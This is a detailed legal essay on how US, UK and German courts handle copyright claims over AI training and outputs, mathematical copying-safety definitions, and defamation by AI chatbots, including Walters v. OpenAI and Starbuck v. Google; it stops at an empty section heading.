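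How Anthropic acquired the files therefore mattered a great deal. A scan of a purchased novel and a pirated copy of it would teach a model the same words, and nobody could tell from the model which one its developer had used. But Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books, roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million titles. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

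Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries. Chhabria gave this less weight than Alsup had, because he had to judge the downloads in light of their purpose, which was training. He ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence before the court.

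The judges disagreed more sharply about what harm counts. Chhabria thought training without permission might often be unlawful because a model could flood the market with competing books, even if none of them resembled the originals. Alsup had rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing writers. Chhabria's theory is effect-based, so it fits awkwardly with a law about copying. If a model floods the market with romance novels, a romance novelist suffers the same loss whether or not her books were among the thousands it trained on.

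The first US appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the startup Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool with material derived from the headnotes of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A headnote is a short summary of a point of law in a judgment. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the Third Circuit held on September 29, 2026 that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them to train a competitor to Westlaw was not fair use.

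Ross's search tool directed users to court opinions and did not write its own headnotes, so nobody could have discovered the infringement by reading its output. The Third Circuit emphasised that this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, nevertheless thinks generative AI companies should be worried (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). The ruling seems most threatening to a developer whose product replaces the source it was trained on. A general chatbot is a less direct substitute for any one novel than Ross's tool was for Westlaw.

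Claimants continue to challenge how companies obtain their data. Mills reports that when Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, they included claims under a US law against circumventing technical protections. Such claims don't require claimants to trace an output to a source, but they do require evidence about downloads that usually only the developer has.

### Is the model itself a copy?

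If a developer trained its model in another country, beyond the reach of local copyright law, a claimant can still argue that the model is itself an illegal copy and infringes wherever the developer offers it. Courts in London and Munich ruled opposite ways on this argument within a week of each other in November 2025.

In the London case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty accused Stability of training Stable Diffusion on its photographs. According to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, there was evidence that Stability had done so, but probably in the United States. Getty abandoned its claims about training and outputs at the end of the trial. In a later ruling on the terms of the order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), Judge Joanna Smith insisted that the order record the abandonment, to stop anyone from suggesting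 that she had decided those claims.

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a British rule against importing an "infringing copy". Smith accepted that people who downloaded the model in Britain were importing it, and that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) explains that Getty argued the model's weights were an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have involved infringement, and did not try to show that the weights contained its photographs.

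Getty proposed a purely production-based definition, under which a model is unlawful because of what its developer did while making it. Smith rejected this, holding that "an infringing copy must be a copy". Mills & Reeve add that Stable Diffusion may produce pictures nearly identical to ones in its training data even though, on the judge's findings, the model does not store the training images. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new and reasonable lawyers could disagree on it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026.

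Getty won a limited victory on trade marks because some versions of Stable Diffusion had generated pictures bearing its watermark. The watermarks are good evidence that the training data included Getty's pictures, but the trade mark claim depended instead on whether people who saw the mark might connect the picture with Getty. This made it easier to prove than copying.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court found two acts of copying, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when it delivered them to a user. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in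 the models.

OpenAI relied on an EU exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works for computer analysis. The court distinguished preparing the training data from training the model and from using the model later. It accepted that the exception covered the preparation but held that it did not cover lyrics that stayed in the finished model. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court's reason was that keeping the lyrics there served no further purpose of analysis.

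The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls it the first European ruling to find that training entirely outside the EU can create copyright liability in Germany. The court applied US law to the training and rejected Suno's fair use defence. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by bypassing its download restrictions. It also compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some of the original data but still counts as a copy.

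The comparison works well for a song that the model reproduces reliably. An MP3 file also stores only numbers from which a player can reconstruct something close to the original sound wave. However, an MP3 always plays the same song, whereas a model can generate an enormous variety of songs and may reproduce a particular one only rarely. If any possibility of reproduction made a model a copy, a program that typed letters at random would be a copy of every book. A court that adopts the Munich approach therefore needs some idea of how likely the reproduction must be and how much help the user may give.

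The legal conflict between the ruling and *Getty* may be smaller than The Freelance suggests in describing them as directly contradictory. Both courts looked for a copy inside the model. GEMA offered evidence that the model had output particular songs, while Getty argued that it did not need such evidence. A claimant in London that could extract its own photographs from a model would have a better case than Getty had, though it would have to persuade the judge that a model's ability to generate a picture amounts to storing it.

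### What memorisation proves

Memorisation can make copying provable for some works. If a chatbot recites several pages of a recent novel, coincidence is not a plausible explanation, and the claimant may not need the training records. Evidence that models memorise long texts has become considerably stronger since 2025. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from a pirated collection called Books3. The amount of memorised text varied widely between models and between books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) showed that long parts of copyrighted books could also be recovered from four commercial models, despite safeguards meant to prevent this.

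The results vary so much that one author's success in extracting her book is weak evidence that another author's book can be extracted. The 2025 experiments undermine both the claim that models store everything they train on and the claim that they store only general patterns. A model may have memorised a work even if one test fails to extract it, since a different test might succeed. Lemley and Cooper note that models can produce near-verbatim copies of works that nobody has managed to extract word for word, and such copies can still infringe.

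Memorisation does not establish infringement either. Haviv and colleagues argue that researchers measure exact matches of text or very close visual resemblance, while a court has to consider how much of the matching material the law protects. A largely factual passage has thin protection, so an output would have to follow it very closely to infringe. An output may infringe a strongly expressive work with much less similarity, and a test for exact matches would miss that infringement.

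The Munich court's approach also leads to a remedy that is hard to carry out. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing six songs as parameters in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany. A company usually can't locate a song in a model's weights to delete it, so Suno may have to retrain the model or withdraw it. The ruling against OpenAI is under appeal.

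### Copying in the output

Film studios have brought some of the clearest cases about AI outputs. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image-generation company, over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader. Copyright can protect a character across many different pictures, so the studios don't have to find the film still the model learned from. A user who types "Darth Vader" also knows the character. Neither the company nor the user can plausibly claim to have created the character independently, so the harder questions are about fair use and who is responsible.

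News publishers' claims rely on closer copying of text. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it gave examples of a model reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI accused the newspaper of using contrived prompts to obtain them. The prompts matter because they help show who did the copying. A user who pastes in half of an article and asks for the rest has contributed a good deal to the result, but if she only asks about the news and receives the article, the developer has contributed much more.

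The Munich judges treated the simplicity of the prompts as a reason to hold the developer responsible. In the OpenAI case, they held that simple prompts do not transfer liability to the user, according to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. In the Suno case, they regarded the company as the main creator of the infringing songs, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *German court’s AI ruling ‘remarkable’*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. The court does not have to follow the adviser's opinion.

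This would help the novelist who received somebody else's paragraph, but a finding that the developer copied the passage does not necessarily excuse her for publishing it. She would still want some assurance that the model won't give her copied text.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues tried to provide that assurance mathematically. For each copyrighted work C, they compare the real model with a "safe" model that has had no access to C. One way to get a safe model is to remove C from the training data, along with anything that shares its protected content, and train again. The real model is *k-near access-free* if, for every such work C, every prompt x and every output y,

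p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(y | x).

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the real model gives output y in response to prompt x, and safe(y | x) is the same probability for the safe model. Summing the probabilities of all outputs substantially similar to C gives the same limit on the chance of copying. A smaller k means access to the work made less difference.

Suppose the safe model has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ of producing something substantially similar to a certain poem. If k is 20, the real model's probability is at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁸⁰. Access may have made the poem a million times more likely, but its probability is still less than one in 10¹⁴⁴. For a model that had memorised the poem and recited it half the time, k would have to be at least 499. The guarantee is useless for very short outputs. If the safe model has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ of producing a particular phrase, a k of 20 gives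 a limit above 1, which rules out nothing. This matters little for copyright, which rarely protects short phrases.

Retraining a large model once for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues propose training only two. The developer splits the data into two halves, with each work in only one of them, and trains a model on each half. A combined model then takes the lower of the two probabilities for each possible output and scales the results up so that they add to 1. If each half-model outputs its own memorised poem half the time and the two otherwise behave identically, neither poem has a high probability in both, so the combined model drops both poems and keeps only the outputs that the half-models have in common. In this example k is 1, because no output is more than twice as likely as it was in either half-model.

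The definition concerns only what the model produces, so a model whose weights encoded its entire training set could satisfy it as long as it never produced anything resembling the works. Under the reasoning in the *GEMA* cases, such a model could still be an infringing copy if someone found a way to extract the works from it.

### Cohen's objection and the clean room

Cohen proves that a near access-free model can still reproduce works word for word. In one of his examples, the model contains a lookup table. Given a description of a work's unprotected ideas, such as rhyming advice about facing life's fears, it returns the matching book from its training data. If the developer applies the splitting method to this model, the half-model trained on the book returns it with certainty and gives every other output a probability of zero. The other half-model gives the book a tiny probability. The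 method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each output, so only the book's is above zero. It then scales the probabilities to sum to 1, so the combined model returns the book with certainty.

This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their method lets k depend on the prompt, and k is enormous for this prompt. But it shows a general assurance that a model used their method would not protect the user.

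A fixed limit on k does not solve the problem, because a user can ask more than one question. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1, and the real model answers prompt number n with the nth bit of its training data. The real model gives the correct bit with probability 1 and the safe model gives it with probability one half, so k is only 1 for each answer. A user who asks for every bit in turn can still reconstruct the whole dataset.

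These models are deliberately artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may provide useful protection in practice. Some experimental evidence also counts against it. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi tested a variant of the splitting approach on image generators. In one experiment, the chance of an infringing picture rose from 0.4% with a single attempt to about 14% when they made repeated attempts and kept the closest match. Cohen regards this as strong evidence of weakness, although their method differed somewhat from the original.

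His alternative borrows from the *clean room*, a procedure companies use to build a compatible product without copying a competitor's. The engineers receive a description of what the product must do but never see the original, so any resemblance comes from independent work. Cohen imagines the same user working with a model that never had access to a particular work or anything derived from it. The user is *blameless* to degree β if, for any such work, the probability that she produces something substantially similar to it, or to another work that the data gave no access to, is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if, for every user who meets that standard, the probability of copying any protected work with the real model is at most κ.

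This definition covers everything the user does, including asking several questions and editing the answers. It also excludes the lookup table, because a user who supplied only a book's ideas would be unlikely to reproduce the book in the clean room but almost certain to reproduce it with the real model.

Cohen proves that developers can meet the standard with *differential privacy*, a way of training that limits how much any one item can affect the model, usually by adding random noise. A smaller value of the parameter ε means a stricter limit. Each copyrighted work must also influence at most one item in the training data, and Cohen calls a dataset that meets this condition "golden". The user's risk of copying is then at most about e^ε × N × β, where N is the number of copyrighted works to which the data gives access.

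With N at 200,000 and ε at 5, the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a one-in-ten risk, which would require a β of about one in 300 million. Cohen's illustration gives one in a million, but this does not follow from his formula. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so even the toast's requirement is near the limit of what a user could achieve. A bestselling novelist would want a much lower risk and might do better to write without the model.

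Cohen thinks building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, enough for fine-tuning, would be feasible but expensive. He calls the task hopeless for the huge collections used to train general-purpose models. Removing duplicate files would not be enough, because thousands of fan drawings, toy advertisements and parodies derive from a single character such as Darth Vader.

### Do these measures capture copying?

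Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that near access-freeness rests on a misunderstanding of access in copyright law. A defendant who copied a poem from the claimant's book cannot escape liability by showing that he would otherwise have found it elsewhere. Cohen agrees that the measure would fail as a legal defence, since a model trained on the poem had access to it. In his view, the measure is useful only because it makes similar outputs less likely.

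Their criticism applies to other tests that compare what happened with what would have happened. *DCS* (2026) proposes to detect infringement by measuring how a model's outputs change when its developer adds or removes a work. Under Liang and Lu's definition, an output depends on a work if the model could no longer produce the output without that work. They acknowledge that their definition is stricter than existing law in some cases and looser in others. If a dataset contains two copies of a photograph, removing either one may change nothing, and the test would wrongly indicate that the output depended on neither.

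The table applies copyright law and the two mathematical definitions to four situations.

| Situation | US copyright law | Near access-freeness | Clean-room definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces a work that appears in hundreds of training files | Infringement, unless a defence such as fair use applies | No useful guarantee unless the safe model excludes all the files | Counts as copying, but differential privacy no longer guarantees protection |
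| The user pastes in a work and asks the model to repeat it | The user is probably responsible for the copy | The model can pass, because the safe model would repeat the work too | No protection, because the user is not blameless |
| The model states a fact that it learned from a single article | No infringement | The model can fail, because the safe model would not know the fact | Does not count as copying |
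| The model happens to match a work that nobody used in training | No infringement if nobody copied | The model can pass | Counts towards the user's risk |

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues argue that such measures are both too strict and too lenient to replace legal judgment. The table supports their argument, but a measure that fails as a definition can still be useful as evidence. If models trained without a claimant's song regularly produce the same melody, as Liang and Lu suggest, this supports the defendant's claim that the melody is commonplace. A judge could consider that result alongside the training records and the user's prompts. Retraining the largest models would usually cost too much, so such tests could only be approximate.

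Cohen also suggests that, whatever the present law requires, the provider should compensate a user who infringes if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Applying this rule would be simpler than reconstructing what the user intended, because experts for both sides could inspect the data. The rule would also give providers a reason to clean their data and keep a record of its contents.

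### Copyright in the generated work

How a work was made also determines whether anyone can own its copyright. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his "Creativity Machine" as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register it. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) cites the case for the principle that the US Copyright Act requires human authorship. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026).

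Thaler had claimed no creative contribution of his own, so the case did not settle how much a human must contribute. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. People can still own what they contribute, such as text they wrote, changes they made to a generated picture, or a creative arrangement of several pictures. In 2023 the Office refused to register a prize-winning image by Jason Allen because he would not give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney had generated. Allen said he had used at least 624 prompts to make the image.

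The rule reflects a view of copyright as a reward for human creativity, but it means two identical pictures can again differ in legal status. If one person paints an abstract design and another generates the same design with a short prompt, only the painter has a copyright. The generated picture can still infringe someone else's copyright if it reproduces an earlier work.

The U.S. Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose generated material but largely relies on their honesty, so an applicant who conceals it can gain a right she would not get by disclosing it. If she registers a generated picture within five years of publication, a court will presume that her copyright is valid. Anyone she sues for copying it would then need evidence that she had generated it, and the prompts that could prove this may exist only in her account.

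## Defamation when a machine makes the false statement

A chatbot can generate a damaging claim about a real person that appears in no earlier text. Defamation law protects reputations against false claims, but in the United States a claimant can't win just by showing that a statement was false and harmful. She also has to prove facts about how it came to be published, especially what the publisher knew or should have known.

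### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary between states, but a US claimant generally has to establish five elements.

| Element | What the claimant must show | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | A reasonable reader would take the words as a claim about real events, and the claim is false and damaging | The statement, read in context |
| Identification | The statement is about the claimant | The statement |
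| Publication | Somebody other than the claimant received it | Its history |
| Fault | The publisher was negligent or, if the claimant is a public figure, acted with "actual malice" | Its history |
| Damage | The claimant suffered harm, which courts sometimes presume | Its effects |

In defamation law, a statement is published once at least one person other than its subject has read it. A man who asks a chatbot about himself and reads that he is a murderer has not yet shown publication, because nobody else has seen the answer. He also cannot find out what strangers have read about him in their own chats.

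*Negligence* means failing to take the care a reasonable publisher would take. *Actual malice*, under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and has little to do with spite. The Supreme Court later explained that a reckless publisher must have had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. The claimant must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence.

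That test assumes that somebody had a belief about the statement. When a reporter writes a sentence and an editor reads it, a court can ask what each of them thought. Nobody at an AI company sees a chatbot's sentence before the user does, and the chatbot is not a person with beliefs or doubts in the ordinary sense. The claimant also cannot simply attribute a state of mind to the company. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware case, Judge Adams (2026) explained that a claimant must eventually prove actual malice in the individuals responsible for the publication.

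The company's engineers know that some answers will be false, but not which ones. An editor looks reckless if they print a newspaper knowing that one of its stories is invented, without finding out which, but not if they know only that every newspaper makes mistakes. A chatbot company is somewhere between these two cases, and where it falls depends on how often the errors occur and what it could do about them.

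English law relies much less on fault. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had published a humorous sketch about a supposedly imaginary churchwarden called Artemus Jones. A real barrister of that name sued and won, although the publisher said it had never heard of him. The defendant also has the burden of proving that the statement was true. Since the Defamation Act 2013, however, the statement must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. This threshold depends on the statement's effect, so a claim over a false accusation that reached only one reader, who didn't believe it, would probably fail.

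How a statement was made could still matter in England, because it could affect who counts as the publisher. In 2009 the High Court held that Google had not published the snippets in its search results, because software produced them without human input. A chatbot company might rely on that decision, although a chatbot composes its own answers rather than showing words from someone else's page, as a snippet does.

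### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The first detailed US ruling on the subject came from a Georgia court in May 2025. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he pasted a link to the complaint instead, he got a reply that ChatGPT could not open documents online, but after he tried repeatedly, it generated a summary anyway. That summary described a case about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, whom it identified as Mark Walters, a radio host. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation.

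Riehl already had the real complaint and a press release about it. He was also on the foundation's board, the law professor Eric Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Within about 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI over what Riehl had read. Judge Tracie Cason at first let the case proceed without explaining why in detail, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. After the parties gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds.

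Her first ground was that the output did not state "actual facts" about Walters. ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could not open the link, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that the program invented things. Cason held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the accusation without checking it, and Riehl had not believed it. This reasoning depends heavily on the reader, because the warnings would have been weaker evidence that the output stated no facts if a prospective employer with no access to the complaint had received the same sentence.

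The second ground was fault. Walters' lawyer argued that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, the ABA Journal reported. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not dispute testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on the subject of gun rights, and had not shown actual malice.

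Finally, Walters had no damages, because he admitted at his deposition that the output had not harmed him. He could not recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires.

Any one of these grounds would have been enough to defeat the suit, which Goldman thinks was so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He worries about the use of industry standards, because OpenAI is large enough to set the standard courts would judge it by, and smaller companies may find that standard hard to meet. He also points out that if disclaimers defeat liability, little is left to litigate.

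Clay Calvert defended the result in a 2025 article for AEI, a think tank, arguing that it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what they read. But the incentive to reduce errors depends on how later courts interpret the case. If a warning alone were enough to avoid liability, defamation law would give companies little reason to spend money on accuracy, because a warning costs almost nothing.

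### Wolf River and Starbuck

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. In late 2024 it noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said Google searches had led them to believe the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. If its account is right, readers believed the claim and acted on it. A local contractor is also more likely than a radio host to count as a private figure, who would only have to prove negligence. Wolf River would still need the evidence about reasonable precautions that Walters failed to provide.

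Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its AI, according to the Verge report *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. He then sued Google for $15 million. His complaint lists 22 statements from Google's AI tools between August and October 2025. They include false accusations of rape, stalking and abusing an ex-wife who did not exist, and a false claim that he had a criminal record.

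Google asked Adams to dismiss the case before any exchange of evidence, and she refused on July 24, 2026. At this stage, Delaware law required her to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and to decide only whether Starbuck could possibly succeed, so her ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone.

Starbuck makes one very odd allegation, that Google's AI admitted to having sent falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the chatbot about this after accusing it of constant fabrication. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule out that the system could examine its own design and had reported it accurately. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also treats the alleged admission as a novel way of proving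 actual malice. The admission is poor evidence by itself, because a language model can generate a plausible account of its own design in the same way that it generates a false criminal record. Google's logs and its engineers' messages would be much better evidence. If they showed deliberate bias, the case would be fairly conventional, since people would have used a machine to spread claims they knew to be false.

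Starbuck has a stronger argument about timing. He wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, and all 22 statements came after the second letter. Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. But if the letters identified the accusations, reached the people who could correct them, and got no response, Starbuck may be able to prove that particular people knew the statements were false.

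Google also relied on *Walters* and on its own disclaimers. Adams replied that Cason had decided *Walters* on evidence, whereas nobody had yet shown what warnings the people who read about Starbuck saw. She added that Delaware does not require a claimant to prove that readers believed the statement.

### The Munich ruling

A German publisher won an injunction against Google on May 28, 2026. In January, someone had searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown with search results, began with "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had apparently confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The publisher complained on February 2, but a search on February 10 still produced a similar answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

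German courts hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after it has received notice of an obvious violation. The Munich regional court declined to apply this rule in LG München I (2026). It reasoned that the overview was Google's own new statement, because it connected the publisher to companies that none of the linked pages connected it to. The court also observed that people can use the internet without AI Overviews but could hardly use it without search results. If Google were not responsible, the publisher might have no remedy, since it could not sue the owners of the linked pages for an accusation they had never made.

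Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The Munich judges answered that the summary was complete in itself and contained no hint that it was unreliable. They added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link. This is nearly the opposite of Cason's view of disclaimers, although she was considering one sceptical journalist who had seen several warnings, while the judges in Munich were considering the public.

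The ruling is narrower than some descriptions of it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that any company offering a generative system to the public "now owns what that system says". But the judges suggested that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, and they did not have to decide this because the publisher had complained twice. They granted an injunction, which does not require fault under German law, and did not award damages. Google said it would appeal, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, and it told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*).

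Other German courts have accepted similar liability under different laws. Vetrugno reports that a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025. Vetrugno also reports that a higher court in Hamm allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationally. A Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for false overviews but rejected a claim by surgeons because the overview was not false when read in full.

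### Section 230 and the origin of a sentence

American websites have a defence that doesn't depend on fault. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Such a provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. This is a second rule based on how the content was produced. A site is immune if a user posts a libel, but not if an employee posts the same words.

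The argument for protecting chatbots is that they only rearrange what other people supply. The internet lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that generated text depends on the user's prompt and third-party material, much as search results do. Courts have protected some automated rearrangement. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google after a search snippet put a man's name next to words about indecency with a child. The words came from an unrelated case listed beside his in the source.

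However, every word of that snippet came from somebody else's page, whereas nobody supplied the accusation against Walters. In the *Roommates.com* decision (2008), another appeals court held that a service loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and inventing the crime seems to qualify. Volokh and Bambauer conclude in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. That seems right for pure inventions, but less certain for some other outputs. If a user types in a false rumour and asks for a press release, the user has supplied the unlawful part. If a chatbot accurately paraphrases a libellous blog post, the accusation came from the blogger and the chatbot supplied only the wording.

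A court can compare a chatbot's answer with the web pages it retrieved, but if the chatbot answered from its training alone, there may be no way to tell whether anybody ever made the accusation. The rule could also encourage companies to build models that copy their sources word for word, which might make them safer from defamation claims but would expose them to copyright claims. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley warned in 2023 that immunity would depend on the technical details of a system's design, and that courts should consider which designs their rulings encourage.

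Neither US case has settled the matter. Cason's ruling did not rest on Section 230, and Google did not raise it among its three grounds in Delaware. Google assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory.

### Liability after notice

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, set out the best-known proposal in his 2023 article "Large Libel Models?". He argues that Section 230 does not apply, and that a general disclaimer is no defence because a newspaper could not escape liability by warning readers that some of its stories might be false. He suggests that a company should have to block a false claim once the person it concerns has reported it. Somebody at the company then knows about the claim, so a court can apply the actual malice test to people at the company rather than to the machine.

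Starbuck's case and the Munich case fit this model well, while Walters would lose because he never asked for a correction. But the model gives no remedy for harm that occurs before notice. Wolf River could not have complained about an accusation it had not yet discovered, and customers had already cancelled by the time they mentioned it.

Blocking a false accusation is also harder than deleting a web page. A chatbot can word the same accusation in many ways or replace it with a different one, as the variety in Starbuck's list suggests. A company can avoid this by blocking everything about a person, but that blocks true statements too. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to give certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. The block also kept other people named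 Brian Hood out of its answers.

Some complaints will be false, and a company that faces damages for ignoring a complaint but loses nothing by granting it will tend to suppress accurate reports of misconduct. The Munich judges thought Google could compare its summary with the linked pages. That is a reasonable expectation when a summary cites sources, but a summary without sources has no linked pages to check against. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download can't block what the model generates on other people's computers.

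### Negligence and defective products

Volokh's second proposal would let private individuals who can prove a loss sue for negligent design. They would have to show that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. One of his examples is checking whether a quotation in an answer exists. The claimant would not need to show that anyone knew about the particular false statement, because the fault would lie in how the company built the system.

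Faulting OpenAI for omitting an affordable safeguard, rather than for releasing a fallible program, answers Cason's objection that liability for a known tendency to err is strict liability. In Riehl's case, an expert might have argued that a program that can't open a link should refuse to summarise the document, but Walters' lawyers offered no evidence of that kind. Such cases would be expensive, since both sides would need experts on how much each safeguard costs and how many true answers it would block. Some AI safety tests include defamation as a category, and their results might help show whether a company's error rate was unusual.

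Product liability law could go further and hold makers liable for defective systems regardless of how much care they took. In the United States this faces a constitutional obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. Calling the statement a product would not obviously avoid that rule. The EU has no such obstacle, and its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. But the directive compensates people only for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover damage to reputation, so a man whom a chatbot falsely calls a rapist could claim under it only if the accusation also caused one of the listed harms.

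### The duty of accuracy in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to keep it accurate, and lets people demand correction of errors about themselves. The duty does not depend on publication, loss of reputation or fault. A wrong date of birth in a chatbot's answer can violate it, even if only the person concerned sees the answer.

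The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested this with complaints about ChatGPT. The first, in 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block the information but not correct it. The second, filed in Norway in 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was and received a false answer saying he had murdered two of his sons. The answer also included some true details, such as his home town. As far as the complaint showed, nobody else had received it, so an American defamation claim would have failed for lack of publication. Noyb argued that a warning about possible mistakes does not excuse inaccurate data.

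It is less clear what a company has to correct. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority said that a language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, preferred to decide case by case. The disagreement resembles the one in copyright over whether a model contains the songs it can reproduce. If the model holds no data about Holmen, there is no record to correct, and the company can only try to stop the output from recurring. A company may also argue that accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing, which is a good defence for a program that writes fiction but not for one that answers questions about people.

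Fault does matter for fines and compensation under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice has held that regulators can impose fines only for intentional or negligent violations, and that an organisation can avoid paying compensation by proving that it was not at fault. The GDPR protects only living individuals, so Wolf River and the Munich publisher, which are companies, could not have used it.

### Fabricated images as defamation

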